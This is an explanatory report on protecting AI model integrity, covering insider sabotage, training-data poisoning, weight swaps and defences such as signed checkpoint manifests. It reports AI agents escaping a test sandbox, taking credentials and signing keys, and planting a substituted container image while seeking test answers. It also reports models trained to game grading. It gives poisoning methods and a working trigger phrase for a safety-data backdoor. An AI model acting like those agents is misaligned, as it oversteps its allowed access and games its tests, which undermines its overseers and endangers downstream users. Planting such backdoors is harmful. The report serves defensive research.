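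Vetting meant to prevent theft carries over fairly well to sabotage. RAND points out that a recruiter can lie about who he is and what he wants to suit an employee's beliefs. He might tell someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast that his scheme will slow it down. RAND had theft in mind, but such an employee might be at least as willing to ruin a training run. RAND also cites an American defence department study of employees convicted of taking material out of their organisations. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study covered only this kind of offence, so it is a rough guide to saboteurs.

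*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal by the 2024 report's lead author, Nevo, has a broader aim. It proposes an American government programme to protect AI systems from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage", with interfaces to the weights that resist "exfiltration or unilateral modification". "Unilateral" is a sensible qualification, since a developer cannot ban modification but can stop one person from doing it alone. However, the proposal reprints the 2024 list of attack routes, which omits data poisoning. Its suggested protections for the interfaces also include limits on throughput, which would do little about a small modification.

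### Where secrecy works against integrity

Keeping something secret requires limiting who can read it, while protecting its integrity requires limiting who can change it and is easier when many people can read it and notice a bad change. Computer scientists have built formal rules on this difference. A developer that cuts the number of readers to prevent theft may also remove the people who would have caught a saboteur.

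At SL3, RAND would let 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of the experts it consulted wanted the total number of people with access reduced to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A smaller group gives both thieves and saboteurs fewer people to bribe, but it also leaves fewer people in a position to find a backdoor planted by a colleague. In a group of five, only four others could find it, compared with 49 in a group of 50, and those four may be the culprit's friends or subordinates. A smaller group also concentrates the power to change the model in fewer people.

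Secrecy also makes outside checks harder. RAND bars third-party services from the weights at SL3 and all third parties at SL4. Outside auditors could still question the model through its public interface, but could not study the weights for signs of hidden behaviour. The developer's own investigators would face obstacles too. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, breaks the SL3 rules because it gives users full access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside their weight enclaves, so an investigator could not run one test, look at the result and improvise another. The developer would have to test and sign each new program first. That rule also stops a saboteur from improvising, so dropping it would weaken integrity.

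A developer could make an exception to these restrictions for auditors who agreed to work in the isolated room. RAND's SL3 already includes a similar exception for outside security testers, who get the system's design, its code and employee credentials.

Preventing theft and dealing with tampering also conflict over how many copies of the weights to keep. RAND treats every additional copy as another opportunity for theft, and recommends keeping copies in a few central locations. But someone investigating tampering would want old checkpoints to compare with the current one, and the developer would want an untampered version to restore. The training records that Banerjee and Aarne recommend make the conflict worse, because each one contains a full copy of the model at that point in its training.

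At SL5, RAND also forbids any way of recovering a lost encryption key, even if the data become permanently unreadable as a result. This removes a method thieves could use to read the weights, but an insider who destroyed the keys to every copy would destroy the model. The federal definition of integrity covers destruction as well as modification.

RAND recommends that at SL4 some monitoring systems be invisible to most employees, who could not see their code or documentation. An insider cannot easily evade a system he doesn't know about. But if someone on the security team disabled it, hardly anyone outside the team would know it had existed. RAND also recommends that at SL4 this team have a veto over any decision about the network, products or working environment that might weaken security. The developer would rely heavily on a small group whose changes few others could check.

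Some of these conflicts are easy to solve. A developer can give its entire staff the hash of a checkpoint without showing anyone the weights, and anyone who can run the check can then tell whether the file has changed. Hashes do not help in judging training data or reward labels, because an unchanged file may have been bad from the start. Somebody has to read the contents, and each additional reader could leak them.

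A company that has to choose between secrecy and integrity will probably favour secrecy. Nevo observes that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, but that a backdoor planted by a foreign adversary for use in wartime would not affect a company's profits in peacetime.

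## Backdoors planted through training data

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change what a model learns. An outsider can attempt it without entering the developer's systems, but it works only if enough of the poisoned data reaches the training run and its effect lasts through all later training.

### Poisoning from outside and from inside

An outsider who posts poisoned text on the web cannot control what happens to it. The next scrape may miss it, a filter may discard it, or the model may learn something the outsider did not intend. Banerjee and Aarne describe this approach as "spray and pray". *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that an outsider can poison only a small fraction of the data without alerting the model's builder, whereas a malicious builder could poison all of it.

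An insider who can edit curated fine-tuning data has much more control than an outsider. He can study the filters, write examples that pass them, and know which training run will use those examples. Fine-tuning also comes late, so there is less subsequent training on clean data that might weaken the backdoor. The same access may let him tamper with the data used to train the reward model.

An employee who poisons fine-tuning data is easier to catch than an outsider who plants poisoned text on the web. A fine-tuning set may be small enough for people to read, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that the simpler kinds of poisoning leave the trigger in the data in plain text. A developer with good logs can also find out which employee added an example, but those logs will not identify the author of an anonymous web page.

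### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion, and more for every larger model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

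The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models had proportionally more clean data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

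The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning the model first. They measured it by perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for text to which a language model assigns low probability. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text was visibly degraded.

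With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents totalled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack still worked. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

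They found the same pattern in a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team used poisoned examples to make Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Teaching OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages with a success rate above 80 per cent took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though Souly and colleagues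 note that the feasibility of this route has been studied less.

The finding about absolute numbers applies to hidden behaviour. An attacker who only wants to make a model worse at everything may still need to corrupt a certain percentage of its training data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the loss of quality on clean text to the share of corrupted tokens.

Producing gibberish is one of the simplest behaviours a backdoor can teach a model, since it requires no judgement about the situation and no skill in carrying out the attacker's wishes. A coding model that inserts subtle flaws for one class of customer would have to learn much more. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern will hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as bypassing safety restrictions, which earlier researchers had found harder to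 instil. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly cautions that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to smuggle out data.

The experiments also did not show that the backdoor would reach users, and Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack. Further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. When the researchers then trained the model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This is encouraging, but the training directly targeted the planted behaviour. A developer that doesn't know what an attacker has planted would have to hope that its general safety training also removed it.

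### Larger models and harder behaviours

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) provide some of the evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, they poisoned fine-tuning data and found that larger models were more susceptible in most of the model families they tested, though Google's Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend. Banerjee and Aarne, who put the number of models at 24, cite the general finding without this exception. The study concerns fine-tuning, so it cannot show what happens when a frontier model is poisoned through web text.

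*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that case. The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

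One kind of trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could turn up in ordinary work. The other was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The table gives results for the more effective of two poison designs after all the clean training. An attack counts as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

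| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The controls are strong evidence that the poison caused the models to issue the command. Models trained without it never did so, even when the trigger was present, and the poisoned models did so in at most 0.06 per cent of samples when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models also did about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, so the developer would not have detected the backdoor from these tests.

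This is much stronger evidence that a harmful backdoor can survive the rest of training than the gibberish experiments provided. Hu and colleagues say the 2025 study had already shown this, but Souly and colleagues reported that their own pretraining backdoor did not last.

However, the quantity of poison was much larger, at roughly 500,000 documents for the 0.1 per cent rate. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 for the largest model, success with the rare string fell from 20 per cent to 1.4 per cent, even though 2,500 is still ten times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor needed. The 1.4 per cent is a rough guide, because it comes from a single training run and an intermediate quantity of poison gave an even lower rate. Hu and colleagues did not report results for the file-path trigger at lower quantities, so the 92.7 per cent does not show what a few thousand documents could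 do.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison used no trigger. When it made up 0.1 per cent of the data, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points compared with a clean model, and clean fine-tuning reduced this to 2.6 points. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent.

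The 2026 studies may not contradict each other, because they planted different behaviours, used models of different sizes and fine-tuned them differently afterwards. A preference that appears in any relevant conversation may be easier to train away than a command that takes effect only after a trigger. Neither study repeated the 250-document experiment on a larger model. Their largest models had 4 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, so conclusions about frontier models are still extrapolations.

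### From a web page to a training run

Even RAND's weakest class of attacker could afford to poison some public datasets. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), poisoning 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, would cost about $60.

Text scraped from the whole web is a harder target, because most posts never reach a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments that an attacker leaves on other people's websites would end up in training data. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the training data for open models, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. They then simulated poisoned comments instead of posting them on real sites. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9 per cent of the comments, and 5.5 per cent of these got through the filters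 of an open training pipeline. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13 per cent that an attempt on a random page will reach the training data.

At that rate, an attacker who needed 250 documents in the final dataset would have to try commenting on about 190,000 random pages, most of which would have no comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation. Their estimated rate could be too high because some sites that display comments block bots. It also describes a single open pipeline, and frontier developers may filter more strictly. The study's filters were built to remove poor-quality text, not to catch an attacker.

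Some governments may already be trying to influence training data. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono's proposal for an American government programme, cites a report that websites operated by Russia publish propaganda for this purpose. Even if the report is right about the motive, it does not establish how much of the propaganda developers trained on or whether it changed any model.

### The DeepSeek R1 claim

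Banerjee and Aarne do give an example of a successful attack on a widely used model. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that the Chinese company DeepSeek used these repositories to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. They cite this as evidence that attacks on AI integrity "are already occurring in the wild".

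The only source they cite for the episode is an article that Pliny co-wrote. He may well be right, since developers do train on public code and the experiments above show that small amounts of text can have an effect. But a model dropping its restrictions in response to a particular prompt is weak evidence of poisoning, because users regularly find prompts that do this to models nobody has poisoned. If the model could search the web, it might have retrieved the planted text while answering rather than learned it during training.

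To establish the cause, an investigator would want proof that the text was in R1's training data and, ideally, a copy of the model trained without it. Hu and colleagues could make that comparison because they trained both versions themselves. An outsider could still run useful checks, such as switching off web search and trying similar prompts that nobody had published. Without such evidence, the DeepSeek case is a plausible but unconfirmed report that someone backdoored a commercial model through public data.

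### How good a filter would have to be

Developers already filter their training data, so the obvious defence is a filter that looks for poison. Banerjee and Aarne work through an example to show how accurate it would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in all. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens, are enough to plant a backdoor. If the filter catches 99.9 per cent of poison, one poisoned token in a thousand gets through, and the attacker needs:

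287,000 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 287 million tokens

This is 0.00029 per cent of the training data. Against a filter that catches 99 per cent, he needs only 29 million tokens.

The hypothetical model is about 385 times the size of the largest one in the 250-document experiments, and the attacker might need more poisoned documents for a model that large or for a backdoor that does something more useful than produce gibberish. The calculation also assumes documents that are too short. Those in the experiments averaged about 1,680 tokens, and at that length the attacker would need 420 million tokens, or 0.00042 per cent of the data.

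Another assumption is that all the attacker's documents reach the filter. Although the percentage is tiny, 287 million tokens is 250,000 documents. If he relied on web comments, and the odds Graf and colleagues estimated applied before poison filtering, he would have to try about 190 million random pages. An attacker with his own websites or code repositories might do better. Still, a filter this good would be a substantial defence, because it would make an outsider's task a thousand times larger.

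Probably no filter is this good. Published attacks have evaded strong data filters, even when the filters were given instructions on what to look for. A filter's catch rate on known kinds of poison may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it works against a capable attacker.

Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never discards good text by mistake, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly discarded 1 per cent of good text would throw away a trillion tokens of it, about 3,500 for every poisoned token it caught. People checking the discarded text would struggle to find the attack, because a random sample of 10,000 passages would contain about three poisoned ones. This is a problem for the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which allows developers to review a sample of the data they quarantine.

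The calculation leaves out one advantage of a filter with no false positives. If the filter caught 99.9 per cent of the attacker's 250,000 documents, the developer would have a set of 249,750 documents, all of them poisoned. The developer would almost certainly notice the attack, and could study these documents to find the remaining 250. False positives therefore waste data and also make an attack harder to notice.

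### Other defences in the data

Developers can also judge text by its source. Hu and colleagues suggest favouring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. Graf and colleagues propose removing comments or filtering them separately from the main text, and being more suspicious of pages that let anyone post without logging in. A developer could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat recently added comments as riskier. These measures would do little against an attacker who writes the main text of their own website.

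Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training on it, which can accidentally remove poisoned content. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish of the kind used in the 250-document experiments, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims about companies, which look like ordinary text.

A developer that knows which behaviour it fears most can search its training data for that, rather than for anything suspicious. For example, a developer worried about insecure code could look for the training examples most likely to teach a model to write it. Banerjee and Aarne consider this more manageable than general filtering, because there may be few catastrophic behaviours to look for, and they list it as an open research problem. Their measures for auditing data also include tracing a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it.

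Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the developer can then examine both the data and the finished model. The developer has this advantage only if it retains the data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend provenance records that include a stable web address and a date for each piece of scraped text. For text written by a model, the record should include the model's name, so that the developer can find everything a compromised model contributed. These records don't prevent an attack, but they make it possible to remove the poison and check whether the same source supplied training data for other models. Removing the poison may require retraining the model from scratch.

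Miyazono proposes testing these defences in practice. In his $250 million pilot, one team would plant harmless, detectable poison in the sources that developers use for training data, and another would try to detect and block it. The first team would be expected to demonstrate the poisoning on released models within 180 days. Unlike in the DeepSeek case, the test would begin with a record of what the team had planted, where and when. If developers also shared their filtering logs, the test could show how much of the poison got through at each stage.

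## Altered or substituted weights and checkpoints

An attacker who can write to a developer's storage can change or replace the saved weights directly, without poisoning any training data.

The crudest changes are the easiest to notice. Banerjee and Aarne discuss setting some of the weights to zero and adding random noise to them. Anyone who inspects the file will easily notice the zeros. Noise raises the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Developers record the loss on a fixed set of test text whenever they save a checkpoint. It normally falls gradually, so they can easily notice a sudden rise between two checkpoints and go back to the last good copy. Damage that builds up slowly over a run is harder to detect.

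They worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker separately trains a poisoned model and replaces the developer's weights with that model's weights. If the substitute performs as well as the original, the change won't show up in the loss curve or the benchmarks. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, so such a substitute seems feasible, at least for small models.

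Almost no attacker could train a frontier model from scratch, and a substitute made that way would be easy to recognise. Weights change only slightly from one training step to the next, so a model from a different run would differ greatly from the previous checkpoint. Fine-tuning the developer's own checkpoint on poisoned examples is much cheaper and keeps both its weights and its abilities close to the original. The attacker needs either a stolen copy or access to the developer's fine-tuning tools. RAND's limits on outgoing data would hinder an attacker who wanted to do the work elsewhere, but not one who did it inside the network. An attacker working elsewhere would have little trouble bringing the result back, because common fine-tuning methods can store the changes in a file less than a hundredth of the model's size.

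The best time for a swap is after the final evaluation, when nobody is testing the model any more.

### From training cluster to registry to server

Banerjee and Aarne consider hashes and signed checkpoints the most promising defence against swaps. Suppose a developer has finished training a model whose weights take up one terabyte, split into 200 files. It could protect them as follows:

1. On the training cluster, a program computes a hash of each file. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. The program lists the 200 file names and hashes in a short document called a manifest.
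2. The developer evaluates those exact files and adds the results to the manifest. Two people review it, and a hardware device that holds a secret key then produces a digital signature, a number computed from the manifest's own hash and the key, which anyone with the matching public key can check.
3. The developer copies the files and the manifest to its registry, a store of approved models. The registry software recomputes the 200 hashes, checks the signature, and rejects the upload if anything differs.
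4. Before a server loads the model, it repeats both checks, using a public key that the developer installed in advance.
5. While the server is running, a program hashes the weights again at intervals and compares the results with the manifest.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodic checks like the one in step 5, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel, so that an intruder who controls the server's software cannot fake the result. They also want several people to authorise each deployment, and a log of who approved it, what tests they ran and how they intended the model to behave.

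If an intruder replaces a file in the registry, its hash will no longer match the manifest and the server will refuse to load it. If the intruder also edits the manifest, the manifest's signature will no longer be valid. Making a poisoned file with the same hash as the original would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is infeasible. It would be easier to steal the secret signing key, deceive the people who approve the signature, or tamper with the program that does the checking.

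Hashing the model takes little computing time. A program that hashes one gigabyte a second would finish the whole model in about 17 minutes, and a hundred copies running in parallel would take ten seconds if the storage could supply the data fast enough. Most of the delay comes from people, because an urgent change to the model has to wait for reviewers.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the signers approved these particular files, but the files may already have been compromised. If poisoned web pages in the pretraining data or fine-tuning examples altered by an insider introduced a backdoor before signing, the files will still match the signed manifest, and every server that checks it will load the backdoored model.

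The developer should also compute the model's hashes before evaluating it, and the evaluators should confirm that they are testing the files that were hashed. If engineers evaluated the model on Monday and computed its hashes on Tuesday, an intruder could replace the files on Monday night and obtain a genuine signature for the substitute.

An intruder could also substitute an older model that the developer signed. An earlier checkpoint, approved only for internal research, might have had little safety training, but its files would match its manifest and its signature would be valid. To prevent this, the server needs a current list of the models approved for release, and the developer has to protect that list as carefully as the signing key.

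Many developers compress a model before serving it by storing each weight with fewer digits. This changes almost every weight slightly, so the compressed files have new hashes that the original signature does not cover. The developer needs a second signed record that links the compressed files to the approved ones, and should evaluate the compressed version that users will get. If the compression method always gives the same result, the developer can check the files by repeating the compression on another machine and comparing the hashes.

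Finally, the signature covers only what is in the manifest. An intruder who leaves the weights alone can still edit the system prompt or the serving software, so the manifest should include hashes of these as well.

### Why training is harder to verify

Verifying a model during training is much harder because the weights change at every step. As Banerjee and Aarne point out, there is no stable reference hash to compare them with. If an intruder alters the weights in the chips' memory between two steps, training will continue from the altered values. The next checkpoint will include the change, and its hash will be correct for the altered weights.

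Hashes still help when an interrupted training run resumes from a saved checkpoint. If the program hashes each checkpoint when saving it and checks the hash before resuming, nobody can swap the stored copy unnoticed unless they can also change the hash.

For the steps in between, an auditor could try to repeat the calculation on a second machine, starting from the same weights and using the same code, data and random seed. The results should match, but in practice they often differ slightly. Computers round their results, so the sum of a list of numbers can depend on the order of addition. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding the last two first gives 0.6. Thousands of chips working together may add their results in a different order each time, and the small discrepancies grow over later steps.

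Even the smallest difference in the weights produces a completely different hash. An auditor could accept weights that are close to the expected ones, but would have to set a tolerance, and an attacker could try to keep his change within it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

### Snapshots, repeatable training and attestation

The most thorough remedy is to keep a record of every step. To estimate the storage this would need, suppose that the one-terabyte model takes 100,000 steps to train. The optimiser, which computes how far to move each weight, typically keeps two more numbers per weight. If it stores them at the same precision as the weights, a full checkpoint takes up 3 terabytes, and the gradients for each step add another terabyte.

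| What the developer keeps | Storage for the whole run | What an auditor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the weights after every step | 3.2 megabytes | Confirm a repeated step, if training is exactly repeatable |
| A full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 300 terabytes | Test 100 saved versions and narrow down when a behaviour appeared |
| A full checkpoint and the gradients at every step | 400 petabytes | Examine each change to the weights |

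The bottom row is close to the step-by-step record that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, which isn't yet practical. Signed snapshots at intervals are feasible now, because developers already save checkpoints during training. Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to run automated tests on each snapshot and sign a record of its training data, settings and test results. An investigator who found a backdoor in the finished model could then look for the earliest snapshot that contained it and focus on the data and changes just before it.

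If training were exactly repeatable, the file of hashes would be much more useful. The developer would keep it with the periodic checkpoints, code, random seeds and data order. An auditor could then retrain from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the hashes matched.

Repeating the whole training run would need as much computing power as the original. Repeating a random 10 of its 100 segments would need a tenth as much, but would catch tampering confined to one segment only 10 per cent of the time. If the attacker tampered with five segments, the chance would rise to about 42 per cent. These odds might deter an employee who stood to lose their career, but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

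Repeatable training still needs research, and making chips add numbers in a fixed order can slow them down. A developer racing its competitors will be reluctant to accept the delay.

Repeating a training run and getting the same weights proves that the recorded code and data produce those weights. A repeat would expose unlogged training data or a change made in memory. But if the poison is in the logged data, the repeat will produce the same backdoor.

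Attestation is meant to detect whether an intruder has altered the program that checks the hashes. The chip uses a key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of what software it is running, and a remote computer verifies the statement. If that software loads only weights that match a signed manifest, the remote computer can also verify that the server is running an approved model. The SL5 Task Force's draft does not include this rule. Some current data-centre chips can attest to their own software, and most of the computing overhead comes from encrypting data as it moves between processors. Attesting to a training run would be harder because the proof would have to cover thousands of chips and the connections between them.

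### Signing in practice

The best-known tool for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. OpenSSF released the first stable version in April 2025, with contributions from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, and published a specification for the signature format later that year. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Publishers can use their own key or Sigstore, a free service that spares them from guarding a secret key for years. Sigstore links each signature to an online identity, such as a company email account, and records it in a public log.

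NVIDIA has adopted the OpenSSF signing format for models in its catalogue. Signing is still voluntary, though, and a signature does not protect anyone who downloads a model from a public site and runs it without checking.

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, keeps each model's version history and displays SHA-256 hashes for large files. A user can compare the displayed hash with one computed from the download to confirm that the file arrived intact. But the hash and the file come from the same site, so this check gives little protection against an intruder who controls it.

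### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for solutions to the tests. Many people build on Hugging Face's models, so altering them would harm many people.

The agents had some of the means to alter or replace models on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with other agents. Anyone with such a credential could have published a new version of any model its owner was allowed to edit. The agents later obtained administrator-level access to one group of Hugging Face's machines and started a privileged program of their own on another. OpenAI concluded that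 they were able to modify Hugging Face's computing infrastructure. Its narrative does not establish whether they could also have changed the stored files of other users' models.

OpenAI does not mention any alteration of a hosted model in its narrative. The agents did change one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and set off its automated build process, but the change never reached a release or the production systems.

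Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company "verified clean" its container images (packaged programs, ready to run) and published packages, but reports only "no evidence of tampering" with the models that the public downloads. The value of that second statement depends on how thoroughly the company checked. Its investigators used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, to reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen credentials. The disclosure does not mention comparing the hosted models with hashes or copies from before the intrusion.

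On 27 July, Hugging Face published more definite findings in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to a passage quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the tests, and the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages. In an update of 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a security company, and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the agents had done in both companies' networks.

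Hugging Face is probably right that nobody altered its models. The agents wanted answers to their tests, and changing someone else's model would not have helped them. The two companies could also compare evidence from each side of the attack. But these checks trace the intruders' actions and do not examine the models, so they depend on complete logs. An intruder with administrator access may be able to interfere with logging.

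Comparing every hosted file with a hash recorded before the intrusion and stored out of the agents' reach would be more convincing. Hugging Face could also ask the owners of the 14 exposed accounts to confirm any versions published while the agents had their credentials. If the owners had signed their models with keys kept elsewhere, users could have checked the files without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

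OpenAI reports that one of the agents caused an internal software package store to hold a container image of the agent's choosing under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could have received and run the agent's version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any other machine had run the image. This is the same attack as swapping weights in a model registry, with a program in place of the weights. A machine that requested the image by its hash would have detected the switch, because two different images will not, in practice, have the same hash.

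The agents also obtained signing keys. They used Hugging Face's signing material to forge an access token and a key from OpenAI's package store to make administrator credentials that the store accepted. These keys signed login tokens, not models, but a model-signing key stored on a machine the agents could reach would have been just as exposed. That is a good reason to keep such a key in a separate hardware device and require two people to approve its use.

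OpenAI's response also shows why a developer needs a complete list of its checkpoints. By 23 July staff had reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of models mainly responsible for the intrusion, and had locked down the weights. Staff then discovered another checkpoint from the same family, which OpenAI shut down on 29 July. If OpenAI's servers could only have loaded models on an approved list, removing the whole family from the list would have blocked that checkpoint too.

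## Insider changes to safety data, reward models and evaluations

The people who build a model are best placed to tamper with it before the developer signs it. Their job involves changing the model, though not copying its weights. Engineers who fine-tune models routinely rewrite safety examples, relabel pairs of answers and adjust grading scripts. A malicious edit may come from the same person as a useful one, through the same tools, with an equally ordinary description.

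Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely to attack a model's integrity. They expect the threat of prosecution to deter some insiders, but the rest already have access and know where monitoring is weak. A company's own security grade may not cover all of them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service, outside the scope of ASL-3, one of the company's safeguard levels.

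### Safety training data

Safety training data teaches a model what to refuse, and an insider would not have to change much of it to plant a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. They poisoned 90 of these pairs (2 per cent) by adding "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. The models then complied with more than 90 per cent of harmful requests containing that sentence, but still refused almost all harmful requests without it.

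Anyone who read one of the 90 altered examples would notice a detailed harmful answer where a refusal belonged. But a reviewer who read 50 of the 4,500 pairs at random would have about a 36 per cent chance of missing all of them. Reading 200 would cut this to under 2 per cent. A program that searched for sentences repeated across many requests would be quicker.

Later training may also undo the damage. After fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on pairs of answers ranked by preference. Sanderson and colleagues did this both with a reward model and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model learns directly from the pairs. When the pairs were clean, both methods cut the backdoor's success almost to zero, so a developer testing the finished model would have concluded that the fine-tuning data were harmless.

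The backdoor was inactive rather than gone. Flipping the preferred answer in a few pairs that contained the trigger revived it. These are the results for DPO with the smallest model:

| Poisoned refusals | Flipped preference pairs | Harmful requests answered when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues present the last combination as a better use of the same 1.5 per cent budget, but the comparison adds percentages of two datasets of different sizes. Half a per cent of the refusals is only about 23 examples, so someone who could edit both datasets would need fewer altered examples in total than someone restricted to the preference pairs.

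A developer might also test a suspicious batch of data by fine-tuning a spare copy of the model on it and looking for bad behaviour. But data can pass this test and still change a model's behaviour when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told an open model with 8 billion parameters to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of integers, so the data contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, and fine-tuned another copy on the mixture. That copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

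Their explanation is that the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together in the poisoned lists. The model can learn to link the German habit to either, and it links it more readily to the task. The clean lists contain the task without the habit, which makes the name the better predictor. A safety dataset might supply this contrast without any effort from the attacker, because most of its harmful requests lack the trigger and end in refusals. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* mixed poisoned examples with clean ones of this kind in its fine-tuning experiments.

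Clarke and colleagues found a weaker effect with harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned the model on conversations in which an assistant games the grading of a task, each with a system prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, a model trained only on these conversations gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 7 per cent of the time, much like the original model. When four-fifths of the data were clean, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. The increase was modest, the model was small, and the trigger was a whole system prompt rather than a name. The result still shows that a reviewer should test a batch together with the data it will join and compare the result with a model trained without it, although two extra training runs for every suspicious batch would be expensive.

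### Reward models and graders

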